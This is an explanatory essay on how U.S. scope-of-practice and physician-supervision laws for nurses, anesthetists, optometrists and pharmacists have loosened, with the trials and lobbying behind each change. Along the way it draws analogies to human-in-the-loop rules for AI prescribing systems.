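# How professional scope-of-practice boundaries have shifted, and what that predicts for AI

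## What scope-of-practice laws do, and how they resemble rules that keep a human in charge of AI

Scope-of-practice laws are U.S. state laws that set which tasks a licensed professional may perform, and under what conditions. They determine whether a pharmacist may give a vaccine, whether an optometrist may operate a laser, and whether a nurse may prescribe a drug without a doctor's involvement. Physicians have the widest scope, and the other health professions mostly perform tasks that legislatures have carved out of it. Legislatures have carved out more over the past century, and nurses, pharmacists, optometrists and others now legally do much work that was once reserved for physicians, often on their own.

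An AI system can now propose a diagnosis or renew a prescription, and some laws require a person to make, approve or be able to stop the resulting decision. There is little experience of how these human-in-the-loop requirements change over time. They resemble an older kind of rule, the supervision requirement, which is a legal duty to have a physician direct, or answer for, another practitioner's work. The way supervision requirements loosened, and the evidence, lobbying and shortages behind each change, offer some guide to what may happen to the newer rules.

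A patient with high blood pressure is about to run out of a daily pill. The drug is not addictive, the dose has not changed in two years, and someone has to authorize another 90-day supply. The decision is medically routine, but who may legally make it varies by state.

### How a practice act works

A practice act is the state law that defines a profession, reserves tasks to it and creates the board that licenses it. The medical practice act is the one that shapes all the others, and it starts from a very broad definition. Safriet (2011), in *Federal Options for Maximizing the Value of Advanced Practice Nurses*, quoted Washington State's as representative. A person practices medicine there by offering to "diagnose, cure, advise or prescribe for any human disease, ailment, injury, infirmity" or other condition, "real or imaginary, by any means or instrumentality". Prescribing or administering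 drugs counts too, and so does cutting or piercing human tissue. Renewing the blood-pressure pill is plainly medicine on this definition. (So, read literally, is telling a friend to take an aspirin.)

The law then bans anyone without a physician's license from doing any of these things. Safriet recounts that nurses once needed a physician's order even to take a patient's blood pressure, and that well into the 1970s only physicians could pierce ears.

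Delaware's act, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, then exempts other licensed workers from the ban, including advanced practice nurses, dentists, optometrists, pharmacists and physical therapists, as long as they stay within their own scope. Each of these professions has its own, narrower definition. *State Practice Acts of Licensed Health Professions* (Hilliard and Johnson, 2004) describes the resulting license as a defense against prosecution. A nurse who renews a prescription for the pill within the nursing scope has not practiced medicine unlawfully, but one who goes outside that scope may face both the nursing board and the medical board.

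Scope-of-practice laws treat new skills differently depending on who acquires them. A physician's license covers retinal surgery, psychiatry and newly invented techniques. Safriet points out that conscience, hospital credentialing and insurers, not the license, keep physicians to their own fields. Other health professionals have to go back to the legislature or a board for authority to perform each new task. When Louisiana's medical board barred nurse anesthetists from treating chronic pain, whatever their training, it wrote that "expertise cannot, in and of itself, supply authority under law to practice medicine".

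Safriet, who argues for wider nursing authority, quotes that line in exasperation. Hilliard and Johnson, who think firm boundaries between professions are necessary, describe the same structure. Under it, proof of competence does not by itself give anyone authority, which matters for any forecast about AI. A nurse or a program could renew prescriptions more accurately than any doctor in the state and still have no authority to do it until someone with the power to change the rule changed it.

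Physicians acquired this license in about forty years. At the end of the Civil War, anyone could practice medicine. Hamowy, in *The Early Development of Medical Licensing Laws in the United States, 1875-1900*, puts the number of practitioners in 1860 at over 55,000, or 175 per 100,000 inhabitants. In 1867 the American Medical Association urged its members to press for state examining boards. Texas and California created boards in 1876, and in 1877 Alabama put its state medical association in charge of licensing. West Virginia followed in the early 1880s with what Mohr, in *Tell Me Mohr*, considers the first effective licensing law, with educational standards and criminal penalties. The US Supreme Court upheld it in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Hamowy, writing in a libertarian journal, quotes doctors who openly wanted fewer competitors and larger fees, while Mohr credits the laws with putting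 a chaotic trade on a scientific footing, and both accounts can be true. The last step was control of the schools. Abraham Flexner's 1910 report for the Carnegie Foundation found most American medical schools inadequate, and the next year he told the state boards what they could do about it: "the power to examine is the power to destroy" (*National Confederation of State Medical Examining and Licensing Boards*, 1911). Many schools closed, including all but two of the historically Black ones, a loss that *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* traces in large part to the report.

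### Three regimes for nurse practitioners

Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with advanced degrees who examine patients, make diagnoses and prescribe. They show more clearly than any other group how much state scope-of-practice laws vary. The usual classification is *State Practice Environment*, from their own professional body, the American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP), which sorts the states into three groups.

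In states that grant full practice authority, nurse practitioners evaluate, diagnose, treat and prescribe, including controlled drugs, under the authority of the nursing board alone, so they can renew a prescription without telling a physician. *Toward a Uniform Classification of Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws* (McMichael and Markowitz, 2020, revised 2023) counts 32 states that had granted this authority.

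A reduced-practice state either requires a collaborative agreement, a written contract with a physician or other provider, throughout the nurse's career, or limits the settings in which the nurse may do some part of the job. The nurse can renew the pill if the agreement covers it. A restricted-practice state requires career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another provider, who may have to sign the renewal. EconoFact's *How Do Occupational Licensing Rules Affect the Health Care Sector?* (2018) contrasts Oregon with Georgia. A nurse practitioner who could renew the pill alone in Oregon needs a supervising physician in Georgia.

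McMichael and Markowitz doubt that the distinction between reduced and restricted practice means much. Whether the law requires collaboration or supervision, a nurse without a physician may not treat anybody, and they treat the two as having the same legal effect. The terms used in these laws vary widely. In *Mapping Nurse Practitioners' Scope of Practice Laws*, Valentine, Carnes and colleagues (2022) read the 2019 laws of all fifty states and the District of Columbia and found "collaborative agreement", "standard protocols", "supervisory protocol", "practice agreement" and other terms. One state required supervision that was "not continuous and not constant". Ten states allowed independent practice only after a transition-to-practice period of overseen work, lasting from 1,040 hours to five years.

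Safriet's catalog of state rules shows what physician supervision can involve. Some states require the physician to co-sign each prescription. Others require chart review, in which the physician reads a set number or percentage of the nurse's records within a set time. The physician may have to be on site for a set number of hours a week, or the nurse may have to work from an approved list of drugs. The written agreement may have to go to the nursing, medical or pharmacy board every year and whenever it is amended. Some rules limit renewals directly, by allowing only a week or two's supply or no refills until the patient has seen a physician. Several states also cap the number of nurse practitioners one physician may supervise, and some limit how far away the physician may be.

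These duties differ greatly in how much attention a physician gives the renewal. Co-signature requires a physician to look at it before it takes effect. Chart review happens afterward, so the physician may see the renewal weeks after the patient has started the new bottle, or never, if that chart falls outside the sample. Ratios and distance limits don't guarantee that a physician will look at the renewal, but only make it more likely that one could. Providers also may not perform these duties in practice. McMichael and Markowitz mention in a footnote that no systematic evidence shows providers complying with them.

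The rules still have an effect when the physician never opens a chart, because the nurse has to stop practicing if the physician declines to sign the agreement or leaves town. Safriet lists this among the drawbacks of supervision, since patients in rural areas lose access to a competent nurse when no willing physician is available.

### Who decides

State legislatures write the practice acts under the police power, their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. Boards write the detailed rules and discipline license holders. Members of the regulated profession sit on these boards and often dominate them, and Hilliard and Johnson report the long-standing criticism that this gives the strongest professions control over their competitors. Courts mostly defer to the boards. Practitioners have no constitutional right to provide a particular service, and patients have no constitutional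 right to receive care that a statute prohibits. Most disputes over scope therefore go back to the legislature.

Payers also influence, less visibly, how independently nurse practitioners work. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, did not pay nurse practitioners directly until 1998. Before then, it paid for their work only as an adjunct to a physician's. McMichael and Markowitz observe that these billing rules tied nurse practitioners to physicians even where state law let them practice independently. Funding can also encourage independent practice. The federal agency that runs Medicare now scores states applying for rural health funds partly on where they fall on the AANP's map, according to the nursing boards' national council, NCSBN (2026). Hospitals add their own restrictions by contract.

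States regulate the practice of medicine, meaning what people do, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products, including medical machines. Federal law defines a medical device as, roughly, a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, which includes a good deal of software. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device and for what stated use. It does not decide which professionals may use the device, and Congress has told the agency not to interfere with a practitioner's choice to use a lawfully sold device on a given patient.

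Prescriptions fall under both systems. Under federal law a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe it, and each state decides who that is. A company that wants its AI system to renew the blood-pressure pill may therefore need the FDA's permission to sell the system, and will also need the state to accept its output as a valid prescription. It is unclear how state law would apply. Washington's definition covers a *person* who prescribes "by any means or instrumentality". Software is not a person, so the definition either doesn't cover the system at all or covers whoever runs it. Legislators in the 1990s, let alone the 1880s, had no reason to specify which.

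### The likeness to a human-in-the-loop requirement

Most of these supervision arrangements could also apply to an AI system doing the nurse's job. The system might read a patient's record, find nothing alarming and draft a prescription renewal. Requiring a physician to click "approve" before the pharmacy receives the renewal is co-signature, and having a physician read a sample of last month's renewals is chart review. A contract between the software company and a medical director who answers for the results closely resembles a collaborative agreement. In each case, the law lets a less trusted party do the work and holds a more trusted one responsible for it.

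Full practice authority corresponds to autonomous AI, meaning a system whose output takes effect without a professional reviewing that case first. By this definition, a system that renews prescriptions is autonomous even if a physician reviews a sample of the renewals afterward.

The two kinds of rules also share weaknesses. A physician can satisfy a co-signature rule by approving two hundred renewals in an hour without reading the records. If nobody has established how closely physicians review nurses' charts, there is little reason to assume they will review a program's output more closely. The supervisor may also be a competitor. By Safriet's account, some in organized medicine have long seen nurse practitioners as competitors, and a physician who is paid for each renewal has a similar reason to doubt the program.

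An important difference, though, is who is accountable once the physician is no longer involved. The nurse still answers for a bad renewal, because a board can take away the nurse's license, but no one answers for one made by software until the law names someone.

### How a requirement weakens while it stays on the books

A supervision requirement can be repealed, but it can also lose much of its force while the statute's main sentence stays the same. This can happen in at least six ways, and each affects the renewal differently.

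| Change to the rule | What becomes of the blood-pressure renewal |
|---|---|
| Exemption by task | Renewals of non-addictive drugs no longer need a physician; new prescriptions still do. |
| Opt-out | Supervision remains the default, but a state or institution may decline it, and where one does, the renewal needs no physician. |
| Emergency waiver | A governor suspends the requirement during an epidemic, and renewals go out unsigned until the order lapses. |
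| Retrospective in place of prospective review | The patient gets the pill today; a physician may check the record next month. |
| Higher supervision ratio | The same physician answers for the renewal, along with those of ten prescribers where there used to be four. |
| Expiry after a trial period | The physician's duty ends once the nurse has worked a set number of hours, or the system has completed a set number of renewals. |

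States have often combined these. Kentucky, for example, joins an exemption by task to an expiry. Since July 2014, a nurse practitioner there who has collaborated with a physician for four years may independently prescribe non-controlled drugs, such as blood-pressure pills, but still needs oversight to prescribe controlled drugs, such as some sedatives. McMichael and Markowitz record only whether a state has granted full practice authority, so they correctly list Kentucky as never having done so. They list Florida as granting it in July 2020, although its law frees only nurse practitioners in primary care. Counting full-practice states therefore misses a fair amount of the change, and counting states that have repealed their human-in-the-loop laws would mislead in the same way.

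Exemption by task also has a very limited early form. *Physician Extenders and the Law* (1980) describes states amending their medical practice acts to let physicians delegate certain tasks to physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Physicians could choose whether to delegate, and they kept their authority when they did.

Ratios are especially doubtful as a safeguard for AI. A cap of four nurses per physician also limits the number of decisions, because a nurse can see only so many patients in a day. A cap of one AI system per physician would not, because a single system could issue thousands of renewals in a morning. A meaningful ratio would have to count decisions.

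It also matters who has to act for the change to last. An emergency waiver lapses unless somebody renews it, so those who want less supervision have to act. If a legislature has instead written an expiry date for the supervision requirement into law, supervision ends automatically, and those who want it back have to win the votes to restore it. A regulatory sandbox, in which a government suspends certain rules for a named company for a limited time and on conditions, starts out like the waiver. Utah's sandbox lets an AI system renew some prescriptions, but that permission ends with the trial unless someone decides to extend it.

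## 1917 to 2000: nurse anesthetists in court, and the trials of the first nurse practitioners

By 1917, nurses had given the anesthetic at every one of some 100,000 operations at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. In Kentucky, by contrast, several hospitals that had once let nurses or medical students give anesthetics had turned the work over to licensed physicians, and the State Board of Health held that a nurse who gave them was practicing medicine without a license. Louis Frank, a surgeon, and Margaret Hatfield, the nurse he employed, disagreed. They and the board agreed on the facts and took the question to court, and Kentucky's highest court decided it in *Frank v. South* (Hurt, 1917).

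Hatfield had taken a special course in anesthesia and had anesthetized more than 1,200 patients, and nobody in the case questioned her skill. Hurt left the medical profession and the legislature to decide whether nurses or physicians made better anesthetists. The court had to decide only whether her work was "the practice of medicine", which Kentucky's statute defined as treating any human ailment by any method.

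Hurt read those words narrowly, though taken literally they might well cover anesthesia. He reasoned that treating an ailment means trying to cure it, which requires working out what is wrong, choosing a remedy and prescribing how to apply it. Frank did all of this. Hatfield gave the anesthetic he chose, in his presence and on his directions, and so acted only as "the hands of the physician".

The board reasonably replied that a surgeon is busy during an operation, so the anesthetist has to watch the patient and judge when something needs to change. Both sides agreed that Frank supervised Hatfield only "in so far as it is possible". Hurt accepted that she might use some judgment but answered that all nurses do. If a physician tells a nurse to give a drug when a patient's pulse quickens, the nurse must decide whether it has quickened. If that counted as practicing medicine, only physicians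 could be paid to help the sick. This argument is more about consequences than about what Hatfield was doing, but the court accepted it, with only the chief justice dissenting.

In California, two physicians, suing on behalf of all other doctors, asked for an injunction to stop Dagmar Nelson, a hospital staff nurse, from giving general anesthetics. Chief Justice Waste (1936) ruled for Nelson in *Chalmers-Francis v. Nelson*, citing the Kentucky decision and relying heavily on custom. Surgeons had testified that nurses everywhere gave anesthetics under the operating surgeon's immediate direction, and one of the plaintiffs' own witnesses said the accepted view was that this was neither diagnosing nor prescribing. Waste added that a surgeon has the power, "and therefore the duty", to direct the nurse during an operation.

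Both nurses won because they worked under a surgeon's direction, so the forbidden acts were treated as those of someone licensed to perform them. This also made the surgeon answerable, and Hurt held that a surgeon must use as much care in choosing an anesthetist as in the operation itself. But the defense was available only to a nurse with a surgeon in the room. Hurt noted that Hatfield had never opened an office or offered to treat the public, and if she had, she would have violated the same statute. This reasoning covers an AI system that drafts an order for a physician to issue, but not one that issues the order itself.

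The courts were vague about how much direction was enough. In *Legal requirements of physician supervision* (1984), the nurse anesthetists' association, AANA, read the few decided cases as leaving hospitals and clinicians considerable latitude, and as accepting that an anesthetist has to use judgment. The association had an interest in that reading, though Hurt's opinion supports it. California's legislature followed its court's ruling with new nursing provisions in 1939, according to state attorney general Van De Kamp's *AGO 83-1007* (1984). Supervision remained the basis of nurse anesthesia in many states, and Medicare later made it a federal condition of payment.

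### Two professions from one shortage

Nurse practitioners wanted to examine and diagnose patients, which Hatfield had not done. Loretta Ford, a public health nurse, and Henry Silver, a physician, founded the first training program at the University of Colorado in 1965. CU Nursing's *Nursing Visionary Dr. Loretta Ford Passes Away* traces the idea to the needs Ford saw in rural Colorado. The work was modest at first. The PA History Society's *Loretta C. Ford, EdD, RN, PNP, FAAN, FAANP* describes a program that combined a year of theory and clinical practice and concentrated on well children in community settings.

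Physician assistants, who examine and treat patients as a physician's deputies, began at Duke University in the same year, partly by accident. Eugene Stead, an internist worried about the shortage of primary care doctors, had first designed a program for nurses. *Physician assistants* (1987) recounts that the national nursing league refused to accredit it, so Stead designed a different profession. (Had the league agreed, there might be one profession today instead of two.)

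The physician shortage gave both programs their public justification. Rural need shaped the Colorado program in particular, because the shortage was much worse than average in counties with no doctor. Returning medics mattered mostly to the physician assistant programs. Medex programs retrained former military corpsmen, who had experience treating patients but no matching civilian profession. Nurse practitioner programs had no comparable use for medics because they recruited only registered nurses.

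Physician assistants and nurse practitioners took different legal routes. A physician assistant works on authority delegated by a physician, under state amendments to medical practice acts. These amendments put more or less the reasoning of *Frank v. South* into statute, and they gave physicians little to fear, since physicians had invented the job, taught it and controlled it. Nurse practitioners already had their own license and board. *Nurse Practitioners, Physician Assistants, and Certified Nurse-Midwives* (1986), a review by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, explained that the law let them act independently when they performed nursing tasks, but not when they performed medical tasks that a physician had delegated. To become independent in their whole job, they had to get the law changed to recognize diagnosis and prescribing as part of nursing.

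Physician assistants gained acceptance faster than nurse practitioners because they worked under authority delegated by physicians. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 16,000 practicing physician assistants and 15,400 nurse practitioners in 1986, and in many workplaces their jobs were indistinguishable. Yet nearly 86 percent of physician assistants were working in that role in 1981, compared with about 65 percent of nurse practitioners in 1982. The nursing figure came from a very small sample, and some of the nurses not working as nurse practitioners may have gone back to school. The agency also cited research in which physicians were more satisfied with nurse practitioners when they had more control over them. Physician assistants had not asked insurers to pay them directly.

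### The Burlington trial

The first well-known test of whether nurse practitioners could replace physicians took place in a large suburban practice in Ontario, Canada, with two family physicians. *The Burlington Randomized Trial of the Nurse Practitioner* (Spitzer and Sackett, 1974) reports the results. For the trial, which ran from July 1971 to July 1972, families were randomly assigned to keep seeing the physicians or to get most of their care from one of two nurse practitioners.

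The trial's numbers are in the data supplement to Horrocks, Anderson and Salisbury (2002), *Systematic review of whether nurse practitioners working in primary care can provide equivalent care*. The trial assigned 1,058 families (2,796 people) to the physicians' group and 540 families (1,529 people) to the nurses' group. Families who disliked their assignment could switch, but only seven did, five of them from the nurses' group.

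Interviewers then asked a sample of patients from each group about their health. In the nurses' group, 86 percent had unimpaired mobility, sight and hearing, compared with 88 percent in the physicians' group. In both groups, 90 percent could manage their daily activities. Scores for emotional and social function were almost identical, and satisfaction was 96 percent in the nurses' group and 97 percent in the physicians' group.

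Four of the nurses' patients and 18 of the physicians' patients died during the year. At equal death rates, about eight of the 22 deaths would have been in the nurses' group. A difference of that size could well be due to chance, so Spitzer and Sackett sensibly called mortality similar. Reviewers judged none of the four deaths in the nurses' group preventable.

To measure quality, the researchers scored how clinicians handled ten "indicator conditions", meant to stand in for the practice's wider work, and how they used 13 common drugs. The nurses managed 69 percent of the scored episodes adequately and the physicians 66 percent. For prescribing, the figures were 71 and 75 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. (Nor, by this standard, was either group especially good.)

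The trial compared only two nurses with two doctors in one practice, so its large number of patients could not make up for the very small number of clinicians. Horrocks and colleagues found no report of a power calculation, which estimates in advance how many patients a trial needs to detect a difference that matters. Based on the published counts for mobility, sight and hearing, the true result could plausibly lie anywhere from about seven percentage points worse under the nurses to three points better. That range rules out a very large decline but not a modest one. A finding of non-inferiority would require a limit, set in advance, on how much worse the nurses' results could acceptably be.

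The more important limit is that the nurses could consult a physician. They managed 67 percent of their patients entirely by themselves and asked for advice about the rest. The Burlington results are therefore encouraging for nurse practitioners who have a doctor to ask, but they are much weaker evidence about those who don't.

The abstract also reported that the arrangement was cost-effective for society but unprofitable for the doctors, because the rules restricted payment for a nurse practitioner's services. The saving to society is doubtful. A later review, *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018), found that this saving came from comparing the practice before and after the nurses arrived. In the randomized comparison, care cost $297 a year per patient in the nurses' group and $286 in the doctors'.

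A second Canadian experiment, *The St John's Randomized Trial of the Family Practice Nurse*, ran in a large Newfoundland practice from June 1975 to May 1976. It again found similar physical, emotional and social function after a year. The trial had one nurse, one doctor and a dropout rate of 37 percent, so it is weaker evidence than a replication would normally be.

### From Ontario to New York

By 1986 there were enough studies for the Office of Technology Assessment to conclude that nurse practitioners and physician assistants, within their areas of competence, gave care equivalent in quality to a physician's. Nurse practitioners tended to do better than physicians at communication and prevention, and in several studies at controlling blood pressure. Physicians appeared better at problems that needed a technical solution, a finding that came from a jail clinic.

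The agency acknowledged that much of this evidence was weak. Many studies were small, measured only short-term outcomes and covered a few practitioners in one place. Some compared nurses with trainee doctors instead of experienced ones. When researchers did not assign patients at random, nurses usually got healthier patients, which made their results look better. Other studies were arguably unfair to nurses because they judged them by the physician's way of working and ignored counseling and teaching. Almost no studies examined care without a physician's involvement.

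The trial that came closest to filling that gap took place in New York. It ran from August 1995 to October 1997, according to Keegan's *Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners*. The trial, reported in *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians* (Mundinger, Kane and Lenz, 2000), recruited people who had visited an emergency department or urgent care center and needed a regular source of care. It compared 806 patients of seven nurse practitioners with 510 patients of 17 physicians. Medical Economics reported that the nurses had an independent practice, prescribing authority and hospital privileges, and had to see patients at the same pace as the doctors.

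After six months, the two groups scored within a point on a standard questionnaire about physical and mental health. Patients with asthma or diabetes did equally well in both groups. Those with high blood pressure had an average diastolic reading (the lower of the two numbers) of 82 under the nurses and 85 under the physicians, a barely statistically significant difference. Patients were equally satisfied after the first visit, but at six months they rated the physicians higher on one of four measures, 4.2 against 4.1 out of 5. The groups' use of health services did not differ significantly at six months or a year.

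The American Medical Association objected that the trial had studied a "narrow population", mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women on Medicaid, according to California Healthline's *JAMA: Nurses' Primary Care Outcomes Rival MDs'*. Harold Sox, an internist, wrote in an editorial in the issue of JAMA that published the trial that the case for treating nurse practitioners and physicians as interchangeable was "far from convincing", according to FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000).

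The association was not neutral, but the trial did have weaknesses. About a third of the randomized patients never came to their first appointment, and those who stayed differed at the outset from those who left. Horrocks and colleagues also thought the trial might be too small to detect differences among sicker patients. Its strength was that its nurses had the same authority as the doctors, unlike the Burlington nurses. But six months is a short time for finding out whether a clinician has missed a slowly developing disease.

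### What the trials add up to

Laurant and colleagues found 18 randomized trials in which nurses substituted for primary care doctors, only three of them American. They pooled the results for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. In the table, a risk ratio below 1 means the event was less common under nurses, and brackets show the 95 percent confidence interval. "High" certainty means the true effect is unlikely to differ much from the estimate, and "low" means it probably does.

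| Outcome under nurses, compared with doctors | Pooled result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4.8 per 1,000 against 6.3; risk ratio 0.77 (0.57 to 1.03) | Low |
| Systolic blood pressure | 3.7 points lower (1.4 to 6.0) | Moderate |
| Physical functioning | Ratio 1.03 (0.98 to 1.09), where above 1 favors nurses | Low |
| Patient satisfaction | Slightly higher | Moderate |
| Length of consultation | 39 percent longer (30 to 52) | Moderate |
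| Prescriptions issued | Risk ratio 0.99 (0.95 to 1.03) | High |
| Emergency department visits | Risk ratio 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09) | High |
| Hospital admissions | Risk ratio 1.04 (0.78 to 1.39) | Low |
| Cost of care | Too varied to pool | Very low |

The findings on how much care patients used are the most certain, while those on deaths and costs, which a legislator would most want to know, are among the least certain. The mortality estimate favors nurses but is compatible with no difference, and it combines very different trials, including some in which nurses mainly assessed patients by telephone. Another meta-analysis, *Substitution of physicians by nurses in primary care*, found significantly fewer deaths under nurses, with a risk ratio of 0.89. The advantage disappeared in trials shorter than a year. It was also larger in trials that had not properly hidden the next assignment from the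 people enrolling patients, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

Critics have therefore tended to accept the results but dispute how much they justify. In *We wish to comment upon the systematic review*, the physicians Rifkin, Rifkin and Horiszny (2011) responded to the review by Horrocks and colleagues. They thought the review's support for a larger nursing role went well beyond its data, and that policymakers should treat it only as a starting point for better studies.

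Their complaint has some merit. The trials in the Cochrane review followed patients' health for 14 months on average, and none did so for longer than about four years. All of them were in primary care, so they do not show what happens in an emergency department, where good studies came only much later. In many of the trials, the nurses could ask a doctor for advice.

In Houweling's 2011 trial of diabetes care, one of the 18, nurses typically consulted a doctor once or twice per patient, for about a minute. The doctor plainly wasn't doing the nurse's job, but a minute's advice may matter a great deal if the nurse asks for it at the right moment. A trial that compares the two groups' average results cannot show what would have happened without that advice. The trials provide fairly good evidence for letting nurse practitioners handle ordinary primary care with a physician available to consult.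 The evidence for removing the physician altogether is weaker and depends heavily on Mundinger's trial.

### Whether the law followed the evidence

If trials had moved the law, states should have loosened their rules fairly soon after good results appeared. The dates don't fit that well.

| Period | Evidence | Law and payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 to 1939 | Testimony about custom in operating rooms | Courts in Kentucky and California allow nurse anesthesia under a surgeon; California adds nursing provisions in 1939 |
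| 1965 to 1980 | Burlington trial published in 1974; St. John's trial ends in 1976 | States let physicians delegate tasks to both new professions; Congress extends coverage to both in rural clinics in 1977 |
| 1986 | Office of Technology Assessment finds equivalent quality | Medicare agrees to cover supervised physician assistants in hospitals and nursing homes |
| 1995 to 2000 | Mundinger's trial runs from 1995 to 1997 and appears in 2000 | Medicare begins to pay nurse practitioners directly in 1998 |
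| 2014 to 2020 | Cochrane review updated in 2018 | Kentucky frees experienced nurse practitioners to prescribe non-controlled drugs in 2014; Florida frees those in primary care in 2020 |

In 1986, twelve years after the Burlington trial, the Office of Technology Assessment still listed restrictive state laws among the main obstacles to nurse practitioners, and it expected very few of these nurses ever to practice independently. The evidence for nurse practitioners had improved since the trial, but many states still required a physician's involvement. The doctor shortage that had justified the profession was also easing, and the agency thought some practices might prefer to hire young doctors, who were becoming cheaper.

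In 1986, Congress extended this Medicare coverage to physician assistants before it covered nurse practitioners, with payment going to the assistants' employers. It did so even though physician assistants remained under supervision and had been studied less. Most of the comparisons with physicians concerned nurse practitioners, and the agency had found little research on how the care of physician assistants differed from a doctor's.

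Differences between states support the same conclusion. Legislators in Oregon and Georgia had access to the same trials, but the two states ended up with opposite rules. The trials therefore cannot explain why one legislature acted and the other did not, though they may have helped supporters in both. They probably mattered because a bad result from Burlington could have ended the experiment, even though a good one only allowed it to continue.

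Evidence also came late for a practical reason. While the law required a physician's involvement, researchers could study only care that involved a physician, so opponents could fairly say that nobody had tested independent practice. Mundinger's team could test something close to it because the nurses in New York already had their own practice, prescribing authority and hospital privileges. A company that wants to show that its AI system can safely renew prescriptions without a physician faces the same difficulty. A regulator must permit the practice, at least on trial, before the company can gather the evidence.

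## 1971 to 2026: how optometrists, pharmacists and psychologists gained drugs, vaccines and lasers

Nurse practitioners asked for most of a primary care physician's job. Optometrists, pharmacists and psychologists asked for one task at a time, such as giving eye drops or flu shots. Some of these requests succeeded in every state within about twenty years, while others have succeeded in only a minority of states after more than twenty.

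| Task | First state | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Optometrists: eye drops for diagnosis | Rhode Island, 1971 | Every state by 1989 |
| Optometrists: drugs to treat eye disease | West Virginia, 1976 | Every state by the late 1990s |
| Pharmacists: vaccination | Washington, 1994 | Every state by October 2009 |
| Optometrists: lasers | Oklahoma, 1998 | 17 states by December 2026 |
| Psychologists: psychiatric drugs | New Mexico, 2002 | 7 states by 2024 |
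| Pharmacists: hormonal contraceptives | Oregon and California, 2016 | More than half the states |

### From eye drops to lasers

Optometrists examine eyes, prescribe glasses and treat some eye conditions, while ophthalmologists are physicians who specialize in eyes and perform surgery. For decades optometrists took pride in doing without drugs. *A History of Scope Expansion in Optometry* (2024) quotes an early rallying cry, "A lens is not a pill", which the profession began to reconsider in the 1960s. Rhode Island's 1971 law let optometrists use drugs only for diagnosis, such as drops that widen the pupil so the examiner can see the back of the eye. This was a small request because the drops treat nothing, but optometrists who could now see a disease had a good argument for treating it too. West Virginia let them treat eye disease with drugs in 1976, and North Carolina did the same in 1977.

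Attaching a set number of training hours to each new power made optometrists' requests look manageable. Washington State requires 60 hours of instruction before an optometrist may use eye drops for diagnosis, and 75 more before the optometrist may prescribe them for treatment. In 2003 the state added some oral drugs, for which it requires another 16 hours of teaching and eight of supervised practice. Legislators considering oral drugs could decide whether a few more hours of training were enough without deciding whether optometrists should practice medicine.

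Lasers were a bigger step because using one on an eye is surgery. State bills usually cover up to three laser procedures. YAG capsulotomy clears the clouding that often follows cataract surgery. Laser trabeculoplasty treats the eye's drainage tissue to lower the pressure in glaucoma, and laser iridotomy makes a small hole in the iris for the same purpose.

Oklahoma was the first state to let optometrists perform laser surgery, under a law that *States with Laser Surgical Privileges* (Barcelow, 2025), a list for Vermont legislators, dates to 1998. *Optometrist Laser Surgery Privileges* (Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review, 2023) gives 2004, but it also mentions laser outcomes that Oklahoma optometrists reported before 1998, so some had evidently started before either date. Kentucky followed only in 2011, Louisiana in about 2014 and Alaska in 2017. Thirteen more states have joined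 since then. The American Optometric Association (2026) counts Vermont as the seventeenth state. Vermont's governor signed a bill in June 2026, but optometrists there cannot use lasers until July 2028.

Opponents still win sometimes. New Hampshire's governor rejected an optometry bill in April 2026 (Eyes On Eyecare, 2026). In November, Alberta became the first Canadian province to let optometrists use the lasers. Three ophthalmology organizations have asked the government to reverse its decision, according to Singer (2026), whose commentary *Let optometrists wield lasers* supports the change.

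Some states let optometrists use lasers without having passed a law specifically about them. Indiana's optometry board read an open-ended statute as covering lasers, and the state's attorney general agreed. Wisconsin's optometrists rely on a 1990 law, which the state reviewed in 2021. Barcelow distinguishes "inclusive" laws, which list what optometrists may do, from "exclusive" laws, which list only what they may not. Kentucky's exclusive law, for instance, prohibits retinal surgery and LASIK and leaves much of the rest to the optometry board. Under an exclusive law, the legislature doesn't have to vote on each new procedure, so optometrists have something like the open-ended license that physicians have always had. Whoever drafts an exemption for autonomous AI will have to choose between the same two approaches, and that choice may matter more than which task the exemption covers first.

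### The Oklahoma laser study

Opponents of laser bills rely heavily on a 2016 *JAMA Ophthalmology* study of trabeculoplasty by Joshua Stein and colleagues. *House Bill 349 Will Allow Optometrists to Perform Laser Eye Surgery*, testimony to New Hampshire legislators by a physician, Szmyd, reprints the study in full.

Stein's team took a 20 percent sample of Medicare claims and found 891 Oklahoma patients who had the procedure between 2008 and 2013. Ophthalmologists had treated 1,150 of their eyes and optometrists 234. Of the eyes that an optometrist treated first, 35.9 percent had the procedure again, compared with 15.1 percent of those that an ophthalmologist treated first. After adjustment for age, sex, race, place and year, the rate of repeats was 2.89 times as high for the optometrists' patients (95 percent confidence interval 2.00 to 4.17). The researchers urged other states to be cautious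 until someone could explain the difference.

A clinician can treat all of the drainage tissue in one session or split the treatment between two, so a repeat procedure does not necessarily mean that the first one failed. Insurance claims do not record which approach the clinician chose. They also do not record eye pressure, so the study could not measure whether the treatment worked.

The timing of the repeats looks more like optometrists planning two sessions than like treatments wearing off. Within six months, 24.9 percent of eyes treated by optometrists had a second procedure, compared with 3.9 percent of those treated by ophthalmologists. By three years the figures were 34.3 and 17.7 percent. The gap shrank from 21 points to about 17 because the ophthalmologists' patients had more of the later repeats.

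Stein's team suggested, though, that some optometrists might be splitting treatment into two sessions to be paid twice. Medicare's fee for the procedure covers normal follow-up care for ten days. Between days 11 and 30, 10.3 percent of the eyes treated by optometrists had another procedure, compared with 1.1 percent of those treated by ophthalmologists. Other optometrists might be splitting treatment out of caution, to limit inflammation, or might not be waiting the weeks that the laser can take to work. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations. Only 23 optometrists performed all of the first procedures in their group, so the habits of a few could have changed the result substantially.

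Advocates on both sides have been less careful. The American Academy of Ophthalmology told Nebraska officials that the finding illustrated increased risks to glaucoma patients. Schuman, Cantor and Heuer, writing for the academy, mention that it helped pay for the study, though according to the published paper the funders had no role in the research.

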